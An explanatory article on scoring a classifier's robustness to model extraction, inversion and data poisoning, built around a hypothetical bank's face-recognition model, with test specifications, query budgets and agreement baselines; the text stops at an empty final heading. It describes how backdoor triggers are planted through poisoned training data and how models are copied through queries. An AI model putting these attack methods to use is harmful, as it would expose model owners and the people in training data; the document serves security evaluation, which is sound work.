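# Scoring a machine learning model's robustness to extraction, inversion and poisoning attacks

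## What a robustness scorecard is and what it scores

A robustness scorecard reports how well a machine learning model withstands a fixed set of attacks, with a line for each type of attack. In an extraction attack, an outsider copies the model by collecting its answers to questions. In an inversion attack, the outsider uses the model to reconstruct its training data. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developers did not intend.

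Suppose a bank has trained a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes) to recognise a few thousand of its clients from photographs. The bank is about to put the classifier behind an API, an interface through which other programs send it photographs and receive answers. The security team gives management a single page of test results. According to the first line, a tester who sent the model 100,000 photographs built a copy that agrees with it on 88% of test photographs. According to the second, a tester reconstructed faces from the model, and an independent classifier matched 31% of them to the right client. According to the last, after a tester altered 1% of the training photographs, the model identified 94% of the people wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular client.

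The numbers are invented, but real results take the same form. No single number means much unless management also knows what the testers could see, how hard they tried and, less obviously, which model they attacked.

### The terms of a test

The *target model* is the model whose robustness the scorecard reports, here the bank's classifier. Its *training data* are the labelled photographs the developers used to fit its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A *query* is one input that somebody sends to the model for an answer. The answer may be a bare label, such as a client's name, or a list of *output probabilities*, one for each class, which add up to one. An attacker can learn much more from the probabilities than from the label alone. If a probability rises from 0.62 to 0.64 after a small change to a photograph, the attacker knows that the change went in a useful direction, even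 if the label stays the same.

A *threat model* describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Every result on a scorecard holds under one threat model and may fail under another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities it lists include query access, control over training data, control over the finished model's inputs, and control over the model's parameters or source code.

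An attacker with *black-box* access sees only the model's outputs, while one with *white-box* access also sees its parameters. Gray-box is the taxonomy's term for the many cases in between, where an attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or have data that resemble the training data. White-box attackers are rarely realistic for a model behind an API, but testers use them to show how the model fares in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box knowledge more broadly, to include the training data. That definition does not suit an inversion test, since an attacker who already has the training data has nothing left to reconstruct.

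### Extraction, inversion and poisoning

Extraction happens after deployment and needs only query access. The attacker sends inputs, records the answers and trains a model of their own on the pairs. This gives them a product that somebody else paid to develop. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how researchers design and evaluate these attacks, notes that current law protects models as trade secrets. A copy also helps with further attacks, because the attacker has white-box access to something close to the original. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard to obtain, meaning no known method obtains one efficiently in every case. In practice, attackers settle for a copy that agrees with the original most of the time, so the bank's first line gives a percentage and not a yes or no.

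Inversion also happens after deployment, and the attacker learns something about the training data. An inversion attack on a classifier typically yields a *class representative*, an image that resembles the training images of one class without being any of them. How much harm this does depends on what the classes are. In the bank's classifier, each class is a person, so a class representative is a portrait of a client. In a classifier that sorts X-rays into broken and unbroken bones, it might show a typical fracture, which doesn't identify any patient. Researchers have recovered actual training samples by other methods, but under stronger assumptions. One attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe uses the network's parameters, and another assumes the attacker knows every training sample except the one being recovered.

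A poisoner acts earlier, while the developers are still collecting data or training. The attacker may want to ruin the model for everyone, change its answer on a few chosen inputs, or plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first such backdoor in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. Later work did the same to face recognition systems using physical objects, including sunglasses and earrings, and the imaginary trigger in the bank example is based on that work. A backdoor attacker must act twice, first to corrupt the training data and later to present the trigger to the finished model. Neither step has to be expensive. According to Vassilev and colleagues,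 a person with modest means can gain control of a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

The families also affect one another. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks and defences, classify attacks by direction: poisoning runs from data to model, inversion from model back to data, and extraction from one model to another. They cite work in which poisoning made a model more vulnerable to *membership inference*, an attack that decides whether a given record was in the training data. They also cite work in which a backdoor made a model harder to extract. The link from extraction to inversion causes the most difficulty for someone reading a scorecard. If the bank's inversion line assumes black-box access and looks reassuring, but the extraction line is poor, an attacker may be able to copy the model and then invert the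 copy with white-box access, which separate tests of the two families would miss.

### Two meanings of robustness

In much of the research literature, a robust model is one that resists *evasion* attacks, in which someone alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the model gets it wrong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the word in this sense and describes a benchmark called AttackBench. AttackBench runs many evasion attacks against a collection of models, gives each attack the same computing budget, and records how well it does as the permitted size of the alteration grows. The results don't measure how well a model resists being copied or having its training data reconstructed.

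Vassilev and colleagues start from a wider sense of robustness, the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks, though they use the narrow sense when discussing evasion, such as in the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Their taxonomy for predictive models sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker violates. Evasion violates integrity because it makes the model produce wrong answers that suit the attacker. Poisoning can violate integrity or availability, since some poisoners only want to make the model useless. Extraction and data reconstruction, which includes inversion, count as privacy attacks.

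The taxonomy classes the theft of a bank's software as a privacy attack, because this field has tended to use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as secrets about people. Traditional cybersecurity would call this confidentiality. A practical problem is that two suppliers can each quote a robustness score without having tested any of the same attacks. For example, one may have tested only evasion, while the other may have tested extraction, inversion and poisoning, as the bank's security team did, but not evasion.

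Evasion and poisoning are easy to confuse when both involve eyewear. Researchers have printed patterned spectacle frames that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. This is evasion, because the pattern exploits the finished model without any change to the training data. The sunglasses on the bank's poisoning line can be ordinary, and they work only because someone put them in training photographs labeled with the wrong name. The bank's 94% doesn't measure resistance to the patterned frames, and no other line on the page does either.

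The bank also cannot infer the score on one line from the score on another, even where the taxonomy puts both attacks under the same heading. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record from a trained model. By definition it protects against membership inference and data reconstruction, but it gives no guarantee against model extraction because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, it is meant to protect the training data and not the model.

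### Scoring a model and scoring the way it was trained

A tester fills in the extraction and inversion lines by attacking the model that the bank intends to deploy, so those results describe that model. The tester can't poison its training data, because the training is over. Instead, the tester usually alters a share of the training data, trains a new model with the same code and settings, and measures how it behaves. The 94% on the bank's page therefore describes a model that the bank will never deploy. It measures how much a given amount of corrupted data affects the behaviour of a model produced by the bank's training procedure, which includes the data sources, the filtering, the algorithm and its settings.

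Published experiments score a training recipe by averaging results over several models. *SCOUT* (2025), which proposes a defence against poisoning for language models fine-tuned for a task, reports the attack success rate, which is the percentage of inputs with a trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output, and accuracy on unmodified test data. The researchers repeated each experiment at poisoning rates of 5, 8 and 10% and averaged over five runs with different random seeds, for a total of fifteen runs per experiment. Such an average describes the recipe, so it would be strange to assign it to any one of the resulting models.

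Testers can check whether someone has already poisoned a finished model. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from an open community of software security specialists, distinguishes this from simulated attacks, which it calls "AI security testing". To detect that poisoning has permanently changed a model, it recommends checking the model's performance against its acceptance criteria. An attack meant to ruin the whole model usually shows up as a large drop in accuracy, but a backdoor may not, since the model can behave normally until the trigger appears. Developers can inspect a model for backdoors before deployment, but Vassilev and colleagues describe limits to this. Many of the methods assume a fixed trigger pattern, and one requires training thousands of additional models. Theorists have also constructed backdoors that no inspection could detect, though it remains unclear whether these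 are practical. A scorecard line that reads "no poisoning found" therefore doesn't establish that the model is clean, and it gives no information about how the training procedure would cope with a future attack.

The division is not exact, because some privacy tests also involve training. In these, the auditor plants artificial records, or *canaries*, in the training data and then looks for traces of them in the model's output. For extraction, inversion and poisoning, though, the division holds well enough to affect how one uses a scorecard. If the bank retrains its classifier every month on new photographs, somebody has to rerun the extraction and inversion tests each time, because the old results describe the previous model. The poisoning result can carry over as long as the data sources and the training procedure stay the same. If the bank buys the classifier from a supplier who hands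 over only the finished model, the bank can run the extraction and inversion tests itself but has to rely on the supplier for the poisoning test.

Real poisoning attacks have also happened during retraining. Vassilev and colleagues list three incidents: the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot within 24 hours of its release in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the VirusTotal malware service. In each case the attackers began after the first release and relied on the system to keep learning from what it received. The poisoning line matters much less for a model that its owners train once, on data they control.

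### Is there a standard set of attacks?

As of October 2026, no agreed standard test suite covers extraction, inversion and poisoning together, so a security team that wants a scorecard has to assemble its own. Vassilev and colleagues complain that defences against evasion and poisoning lack reliable benchmarks, which makes results from different papers "routinely incomparable". NIST plans to update its taxonomy of attacks every year, but the taxonomy does not prescribe tests.

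Researchers are still building benchmarks for one attack family at a time. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) covers inversion, and *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) covers membership inference. The latter shows how much the threat model can matter within a single family. It runs each attack in two modes, one for an auditor who may tune the attack with the true membership labels and one for an attacker who has to tune it on substitute models and outside data.

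*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from large language models, includes defences that try to prove afterwards that a suspect model is a copy. A higher score is stronger evidence of copying for one of these defences but weaker evidence for another, so the paper reports the raw scores without merging them. If scores for one kind of defence against one family of attack are this hard to combine, a common scale for extraction, inversion and poisoning is unlikely soon.

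Each of the tools that OWASP lists covers only some of the threats. Standards bodies have begun to cover the attack families together, at least in their documents. According to the commentary site ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, inversion and model stealing.

The closest thing to a common test plan is *prEN 18282*, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that is meant to support the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. It has separate clauses on poisoning resistance testing, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and acceptance criteria. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, with publication listed for January 2027, and it carries a warning that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard yet. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider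 may use an alternative and justify the choice in the technical documentation, so two providers could presumably both conform while taking different measures.

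## Choosing the attacks and fixing what the attacker may use

A security team that builds its own attack suite should settle the design before it sees any results. Otherwise a tester can stop an attack as soon as the results look good, and readers of the scorecard can't tell whether the model is robust or the test was weak. OWASP recommends a similar order: define the scope, study the system, identify the threats, write the attack scenarios, and then start testing.

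### Listing what is worth attacking

The choice of attacks starts with what the owner would mind losing. OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists the intellectual property in a model, the confidentiality of its training and test data, and the integrity of that data. These correspond closely to extraction, inversion and poisoning. The bank from the previous section would probably mind a stranger reconstructing its clients' faces much more than a competitor copying its classifier, so it should put more effort into the inversion test. Other owners can leave out some attacks. If developers have already published a model's parameters, for instance, nobody needs to extract them through an API.

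Checklists help a team notice what it has forgotten. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has 32 tests in four groups: application, model, infrastructure and data. At least eight tests, spread across all four groups, concern extraction, inversion, poisoning or closely related attacks. Model extraction is an application test, inversion and poisoned training sets are model tests, poisoning during fine-tuning is an infrastructure test, and exposure of training data is a data test. A company that gives each group to a different department will have to gather the results from all of them to fill in a scorecard. The guide is fairly new, and OWASP still classes it as an incubator project.

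MITRE ATLAS, a longer list, is a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. Version 5.3.0 has 84 techniques under 16 tactics, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a paper that introduces a testing toolkit. The toolkit attaches ATLAS identifiers to its attack categories, which is worth copying because two teams may use different names for the same attack. But the bank can't use the catalogue to decide how many queries to allow, because that depends on its own service.

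Some items on the list will go untested for lack of time or tools. In its advice on testing AI agents, OWASP asks testers to report untested items explicitly because "coverage gaps are findings". The same rule suits a scorecard, because a reader could easily mistake a missing line for a clean result.

### Stating the attacker's access and data

*ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021; presented at USENIX Security 2022) provides a good design for testing extraction and inversion. Its software runs both attacks, along with membership inference and *attribute inference*, against the same image classifiers. In attribute inference, the attacker uses a model to learn something about a person that the model was never meant to predict. For example, a model trained to estimate age from a photograph may also encode information about race.

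The design sorts attackers by their access to the target model, which is black-box or white-box, and by their *auxiliary data*, meaning the data they hold before the attack begins. An attacker may have part of the training data, perhaps because some of it is public. Others may have a *shadow dataset*, which contains different records drawn from the same distribution as the training data, or no data at all. This gives six cases, and Liu and colleagues tested five. They left out the black-box attacker with no data because such an attack is unlikely to succeed. They matched attacks to cases as follows.

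| Auxiliary data | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the training data | Membership inference, extraction | Membership inference, attribute inference |
| Shadow dataset | Membership inference, extraction | Membership inference, attribute inference, inversion |
| None | Not tested | Inversion |

The black-box column contains no inversion attack. Both inversion attacks in the table use the model's parameters to calculate how to change an image so that the model becomes more confident. Liu and colleagues left out a black-box version because it performs less well, which makes sense in a study of strong attacks. But if the bank copied the table unchanged, its inversion result would cover only an attacker who has the parameters, not an outsider who has only the API. The bank should run both tests. The white-box result still matters because parameters can leak and an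 attacker may be able to invert an extracted copy.

"Black-box" also covers attackers with different amounts of information. In ML-Doctor's extraction attack, the attacker knows the target model's architecture, builds the copy to the same design, and receives the full list of output probabilities. An attacker who sees only class names has less information, so even for black-box access, a specification should include what the API returns and what the attacker knows about the architecture.

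The shadow dataset favors the attacker because Liu and colleagues made it by splitting one dataset at random, so it resembles the training data about as closely as any separate data could. Photographs that an attacker collects from the internet will differ in cameras, lighting and people. Whether the attacker holds real training records or shadow data seems to matter little by comparison. In one test on a face dataset, attribute inference was right 71.9% of the time with part of the training data and 72.6% with shadow data. Liu and colleagues also found that using training data gave no significant advantage for membership inference or extraction. A team short of time could reasonably drop the top row of the table and add one for an attacker whose data come from a different source.

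Poisoning doesn't fit in this table because it depends on the attacker's ability to change the training data, not on their access to the finished model. ML-Doctor has no poisoning attack, though its developers planned to add tools for it. For poisoning, the specification has to include how many records the attacker can alter, whether they control the labels as well as the inputs, and what they know about the training procedure. At the bank, a contractor who labels photographs could put the wrong name on them. A client can't change the labels, but can send in fifty correctly labeled photographs of themselves wearing the same sunglasses and hope the classifier learns to associate the sunglasses with their name.

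### Choosing the attacks

Liu and colleagues chose one representative attack for each entry in the table, ten in all: four for membership inference and two each for inversion, attribute inference and extraction. This keeps the suite small and reasonably balanced, but if the only attack for an entry is weak, the model will look more robust than it is. Attacks also become outdated. ML-Doctor's extraction attack dates from 2016 and one of its inversion attacks from 2015. A team building a suite in 2026 can keep the table but should replace most of the attacks.

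Many teams will start instead from the attacks a toolkit offers, which are mostly evasion attacks. OWASP's review of ten open-source tools, current to September 2024, lists all ten as testing evasion. It lists only one, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), as testing model theft through queries, and lists the same tool as testing inversion and membership inference. LF AI's undated *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page reports 39 attacks in four modules, which cover evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. Talluri, who is comparing Microsoft's Counterfit with his own toolkit, says Counterfit is limited to evasion.

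A tool's documentation is worth checking as well as any summary of it. OWASP's review credits no tool for "training data poisoning", although ART has a poisoning module. The review credits ART under a different heading, for poisoning of the model during development.

Talluri's toolkit, Auto-ART, is newer and broader, but the imbalance remains. By his count, it has more than 37 evasion attacks, more than 10 poisoning attacks, more than 8 inference attacks and 3 extraction attacks. (These add up to at least 58, while a chart in the same paper gives a total of 53 across all categories.) The toolkit also calculates a security score:

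S = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − mean attack success rate) + 0.2 × certified robustness

Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which the tester has a guarantee that no alteration up to a given size will change the answer. Talluri's experiments cover only evasion, so the paper doesn't show how the score behaves with a mixed suite. Suppose a team runs 58 attacks in the proportions above and weights them equally. Evasion then makes up 64% of the mean and extraction 5%. If all three extraction attacks go from complete failure to complete success, the mean attack success rate rises by 3/58, or about 5 percentage points, and the score falls by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop of 8 percentage points in the average success of the evasion attacks would cancel this out, so the bank could put a model that anyone can copy behind its API and see no change in the total.

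The total would also change if somebody added ten more evasion attacks to the toolkit, even if the model stayed the same. Averaging within each family before averaging across families would fix that problem. Reporting only the most successful attack in each family would partly help, but the best of 37 attempts will usually beat the best of 3 even when the model is equally weak against both families, because the testers tried harder at one. Balancing effort across families is more useful, and the team needs budgets to do that.

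### Setting budgets

For evasion tests, OWASP advises testers to keep searching up to the maximum effort that the relevant attacker would be able and willing to make. Its example is a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. Direct attacks on the model find nothing harmful. But according to the risk analysis, a likely attacker is a machine learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a substitute model on a database of horse photographs and uses it to prepare altered images. One of these would cause unacceptable harm when sent to the real model, so the model fails the test, though it would have passed if the tester had assumed a less patient attacker.

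The natural unit for an extraction budget is the query. If the bank's API accepts 5,000 photographs a day from each account, and a plausible attacker has one account and would wait twenty days, the budget is 100,000 queries. An attacker with ten accounts could send as many in two days, so the bank should state the assumed number of accounts alongside the budget. Reporting results at a few smaller budgets, such as 1,000 and 10,000 queries, also helps show whether a tighter limit would make any difference.

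ML-Doctor has no common query budget. Its extraction attacker queries the target model with the images in its auxiliary dataset, so the number of queries depends on the size of the original dataset. A quarter of CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs, is about 50,650 images, while a quarter of STL10, which has 13,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, is 3,250. The attacker could therefore send more than fifteen times as many queries to one target model as to another. The number of queries also differs between attackers, though by less. The attacker with part of the training data had 70% of a quarter of the dataset, while the attacker with shadow data had a whole quarter. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker with training data made worse copies, and suggest this is because a model's very confident answers about its own training data carry less information. Having 30% fewer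 queries may also be part of the reason.

A white-box inversion attack needs no API queries, because the attacker already has the model and can run it locally. Its budget is computing time or a number of optimisation steps. ML-Doctor allows up to 3,000 steps for its simpler inversion attack and 1,500 for the other, which must first train an image generator. Auxiliary records need a separate limit, because a generator trained on a million faces will usually produce better images than one trained on a thousand.

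The poisoning budget is the number of records the attacker alters, and a specification should give it both as a count and as a share of the training data. If the bank has 200,000 training photographs, even a 1% budget is 2,000 photographs, forty times as many as a client with fifty photographs could alter.

A team could convert all of these budgets into money, but keeping them in separate units shows which of the bank's defences would change the result. The bank can reduce an attacker's queries with a rate limit, and poisoned records by checking who supplies its photographs. It has no control over how much computing time an attacker rents.

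### Splitting the data and repeating the runs

Liu and colleagues randomly divided each dataset into four equal parts with no overlap. They trained the target model on one part and reserved another for testing it. The attacker had the other two, and could train a shadow model on one and use the other as examples the shadow model had never seen. Keeping the parts separate prevents inflated results. For example, if an extracted copy's agreement with the target model were measured on the images used to train the copy, it could have memorised the answers.

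The four datasets and five model architectures produced 20 target models. All 20 reached 100% accuracy on their training data but only 52% to 92% on new images, so the results apply to models that had thoroughly memorised their training data. This design suits researchers comparing attacks across models, but a bank has one model to test and won't train it on only a quarter of its photographs to make the test tidier. The bank only has to set aside some client photographs before training and find the attacker's data elsewhere.

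The bank should split the face photographs by person rather than at random, so that the attacker's data contains no clients. Otherwise, a generator trained on other pictures of the same clients may produce a good likeness without learning much from the model. ML-Doctor is designed to take the training data as input along with the model, so a bank that bought its classifier from a supplier would need the supplier's help to run all of ML-Doctor.

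Liu and colleagues ran every experiment ten times and reported the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how much results varied between runs. One of their comparisons shows why repeated runs are necessary. They tested *knowledge distillation*, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, as a defence against membership inference. With black-box access and shadow data, the attack's mean accuracy on one STL10 model fell from 68.2% to 61.6%, with standard deviations of 5.3 and 6.9 percentage points. If the runs vary independently and roughly normally, a tester who ran the attack once on each model would find the defended model more vulnerable about one time in five. Extraction results varied much less, usually by under 2 percentage points, so a team with limited time can repeat extraction less often than membership inference.

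The specification should also state what changes from one run to the next. Restarting an attack with a new random seed takes little compute, but each poisoning run requires training another model from scratch. When testing a live service, the team should use the same version and settings as in production. OWASP's advice on testing for malicious prompts recommends sending attacks through the system's API rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes any filters. To avoid waiting twenty days, the bank's testers could lift the daily limit for their own account, as long as they count the queries themselves and leave every other defence switched on.

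### A sample specification

The bank's specification might look like this. The numbers are invented and based on a training set of 200,000 photographs of 4,000 clients. A GPU-hour is one hour of work on one graphics processor.

| Test | What the attacker can see or change | Auxiliary data | Budget | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Sees all output probabilities; knows the architecture | 100,000 photographs of people who are not clients | 100,000 queries, with results also at 1,000 and 10,000; 100 GPU-hours per run | 10 copies |
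| Inversion through the API | Sees all output probabilities | The same 100,000 photographs | 1,000 queries for each of 100 clients; 100 GPU-hours per run | 10 attacks |
| Inversion with the parameters | Sees the parameters and all outputs | The same 100,000 photographs | 3,000 optimisation steps for each of the same 100 clients; 100 GPU-hours per run | 10 attacks |
| Poisoning by a labelling contractor | Changes images and labels | The photographs the contractor handles | 2,000 poisoned photographs (1% of the training data) | 10 trained models |
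| Poisoning by a client | Changes images but not labels | The client's own photographs | 50 poisoned photographs (0.025% of the training data) | 10 trained models |

The two inversion tests use the same clients and the same auxiliary photographs, so any difference between them comes from the attacker's access and the method it permits. The extraction test and the API inversion test each allow 100,000 queries because both attackers face the same daily limit. If the bank raises that limit, it has to run both tests again. For the poisoning tests, the bank also trains ten models on clean data for comparison. This brings the total to thirty training runs, so the poisoning tests probably need the most computation of any on the page.

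Below the table, the bank lists what it left out: evasion, theft of the model file from its servers, and attackers who already hold some of the training photographs.

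## Testing resistance to model extraction

To find out whether an outsider could copy a model, a tester carries out the attack. The tester queries the target model, trains a second model, called the *substitute*, on the recorded answers, and compares the two on held-out data, which was not used in training either model.

ML-Doctor follows these steps closely. It trains the substitute to minimise the squared difference between its output probabilities and those the target returned. Liu and colleagues trained each substitute for 50 passes through the recorded answers, compared with 300 passes for each target. They then compared the two models on the quarter of the dataset reserved for testing.

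The bank can do the same, but it should compare the substitute with the classifier on client photographs that it set aside before training. A copy is useful only if it recognises clients. The bank's tester queries the classifier with photographs of strangers, so a substitute could match the classifier closely on strangers and still be poor at telling clients apart.

### What counts as a good copy

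*Task accuracy* is the share of held-out inputs that the substitute gets right. *Agreement*, also called fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) connects the two measures to different attackers. A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while someone preparing further attacks wants a copy that also reproduces the target's mistakes. The two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect. If the target is right on 90 images out of 100, a substitute that is right on all 100 agrees with it on only 90.

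Reporting both accuracy and agreement also shows roughly how many of the target's mistakes the substitute has copied. An image that both models get right counts equally towards the two measures, so any difference between them comes from images the target gets wrong. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' tests, the target was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The best substitute was 93.29% accurate and agreed with the target on 93.99% of the images. The difference, 0.70 percentage points, is the share of images on which the substitute repeated the target's mistake minus the share on which it corrected it. The target got 4.25% of the images wrong, so the substitute can have repeated its mistakes on at most about 2.5% of them all. The substitute therefore failed to reproduce at least two-fifths of the target's errors, despite 94% agreement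 overall.

*Functional equivalence* is much stricter, requiring the two models to give the same output on every possible input, even those nobody would ever send. Identical parameters would be stricter still, but an attacker can't recover them from outputs alone. In many networks, for example, doubling the parameters that feed into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it changes none of the outputs.

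Jagielski and colleagues built an attack that recovers a functionally equivalent copy of a network with one hidden layer. The network's function is made of flat pieces, and each crease between two pieces marks where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker moves along a line through the space of inputs, finds the creases, and works out each neuron's weights from the change in slope. The attack requires the network's raw outputs at 64-bit precision, before the network converts them into probabilities.

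Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking functional equivalence is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of parameters. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) therefore require only that the outputs differ by no more than a small amount on all but a tiny share of inputs. For some networks, they could match up the neurons and calculate a guaranteed limit on the difference. They also ran a billion inputs through both models and recorded the largest difference, which took under an hour per network. An exact check exists, but the computation it needs grows exponentially, so it works only for small networks. For a classifier the size of the bank's, the tester should report accuracy and agreement and list functional equivalence as untested.

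Some researchers also report *transferability*, the share of inputs altered to fool the substitute that also fool the target. It depends heavily on how large an alteration the tester allows. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* lists 12 papers that measured it, with maximum alterations ranging from 0.01 to 0.90, so their scores aren't comparable. If a suite includes transferability, the specification has to fix the method and size of the alteration.

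Agreement has a milder version of the same problem, because it depends on which inputs are compared. Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The substitutes agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the target, and 60.2% of images of random noise.

### Results at several query budgets

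An agreement score also needs to be reported with the number of queries the attack used. The table shows percentage agreement from Jagielski and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Target model | Attack | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary training | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.4 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
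| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 53.6 | 74.0 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.8 | 91.4 | 94.0 |

The ordinary attack trains only on the images it has sent to the target. MixMatch, a training method, also guesses labels for images the attacker holds but hasn't sent, and learns from those. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks are less than 7 points apart at 4,000 queries but 35 points apart at 250. A team that ran only the ordinary attack might conclude that a limit of 250 queries makes copying impractical, even though the MixMatch attack comes close to copying the target within that limit.

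The ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 is still improving quickly at 4,000 queries, so its last figure is a poor guide to what an attacker who sent more queries would achieve. MixMatch on SVHN has almost stopped improving by 1,000 queries. *I Stolenly Swear* distinguishes the query budget, the most queries an attacker could send, from the number an attack needs before it stops improving. Papers often report only the budget, which can make an attack seem to need more queries than it does.

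MixMatch's results generously assume that the attacker has all of the target's training images and lacks only the labels. Attackers with no real images can generate artificial ones, but they need far more queries. *I Stolenly Swear* finds that these data-free attacks typically use at least 100 queries per record in the target's training set. For the bank's 200,000 photographs, that would be 20 million queries, which would take one account limited to 5,000 a day almost eleven years.

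### How much agreement comes without an attack

Two good classifiers of the same images will agree most of the time even if they are unrelated. An agreement score therefore needs a *no-attack baseline*, the agreement an attacker would get without access to the target.

In ML-Doctor's tests of ResNet18, a widely used image network, the substitute agreed with the target on 92.7% of test images for Fashion-MNIST but only 52.4% for STL10, a dataset of animal and vehicle pictures. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the images, which makes it harder for the attacker to assemble comparable data. Another possible cause is the number of queries, about 17,500 for Fashion-MNIST and at most 3,250 for STL10. The targets also differed in test accuracy, at 90.9% and 52.4%, and a substitute that labels images correctly will agree less often with a less accurate target.

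A simple calculation gives a first baseline. Suppose someone trains a model with the same accuracy, *a*, without querying the target, and suppose its errors are independent of the target's. Both models are right with probability *a*². Both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)², and with ten classes they then pick the same wrong answer one time in nine. Expected agreement is

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² / 9

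which comes to 0.827 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.300 for STL10. One can then ask how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the attack covered:

share of gap closed = (agreement − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This gives 0.58 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.32 for STL10. These figures are only illustrative, because they wrongly assume that errors are independent. Some images are hard for every model, and different models tend to make the same mistakes on them.

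Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of this effect in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and found that the networks in a pair disagreed with each other about as often as each was wrong. In one experiment, ResNet18 models trained on separate sets of CIFAR-10 images had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of test images. They therefore agreed on 65.2%, whereas the formula for independent errors predicts about 45%.

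Jiang and colleagues' explanation depends on calibration. Suppose we train the same network a hundred times and collect the images that 70 of the runs label "cat". If the runs are well calibrated as a group, about 70% of those images really are cats. Comparing one run with another is then statistically much like comparing it with the true label, so the disagreement rate matches the error rate.

If this holds for ML-Doctor's models, the baseline is close to the target's accuracy, and the results look quite different.

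| | Fashion-MNIST | STL10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's test accuracy | 0.909 | 0.524 |
| Substitute's agreement with the target | 0.927 | 0.524 |
| Baseline with independent errors | 0.827 | 0.300 |
| Share of gap closed | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Baseline equal to the target's accuracy | 0.909 | 0.524 |
| Share of gap closed | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Measured against the second baseline, the STL10 attacker may have gained nothing from the queries beyond what the true labels of the same pictures would have provided, but this estimate of zero is imprecise. Jiang and colleagues also trained on as few as 2,000 images, where error rates reached 50 to 60%, and found that error and disagreement still matched to within about 10%. Applied to STL10, that margin puts the baseline between 0.47 and 0.57. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can get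 worse as disagreement rises, so the rule that error matches disagreement is least dependable for inaccurate models like this one. It's better to measure the baseline than to assume it, by training a few models on the attacker's data with true labels and recording how often they agree with the target.

The baseline also affects some of ML-Doctor's broader conclusions. Liu and colleagues found that overfitted models, which do much better on their training data than on new data, are harder to copy. They suggest this is because such models have memorised data the attacker doesn't have. But all 20 targets were 100% accurate on their training data, so the measure of overfitting is the same as the test error. Models with a high test error agree less with any other model, including models whose owners never queried them. The explanation may still be right, but raw agreement can't confirm it.

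A defence can also appear to resist extraction because it makes the target less accurate. Liu and colleagues report that DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to provide differential privacy, reduces the risk of extraction on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. For a small network with one noise setting, agreement between the attacker's copy and the target fell from 0.907 to 0.845, but the target's accuracy also fell, from 0.818 to 0.698. If the target's accuracy is the baseline, the attacker closed 0.49 of the gap to full agreement both with and without DP-SGD, so the apparent protection may only reflect the target's lower accuracy. With the other noise setting, the share fell to 0.36. These figures are rough because the baseline relies on Jiang and colleagues' rule, which concerns two models trained in the same way, and here only the target was trained with noise.

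The top of the scale also needs care. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the target's exact training images and settings for Fashion-MNIST, and agreement still peaked at 93.7%, because training involves randomness that the attacker can't reproduce. With different random seeds it was 93.4%. ML-Doctor's 0.927 may therefore be close to the most this kind of attack can achieve, though the limit varies between models, and Liu and colleagues recorded 0.940 against one of theirs.

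### What the target's answers are worth

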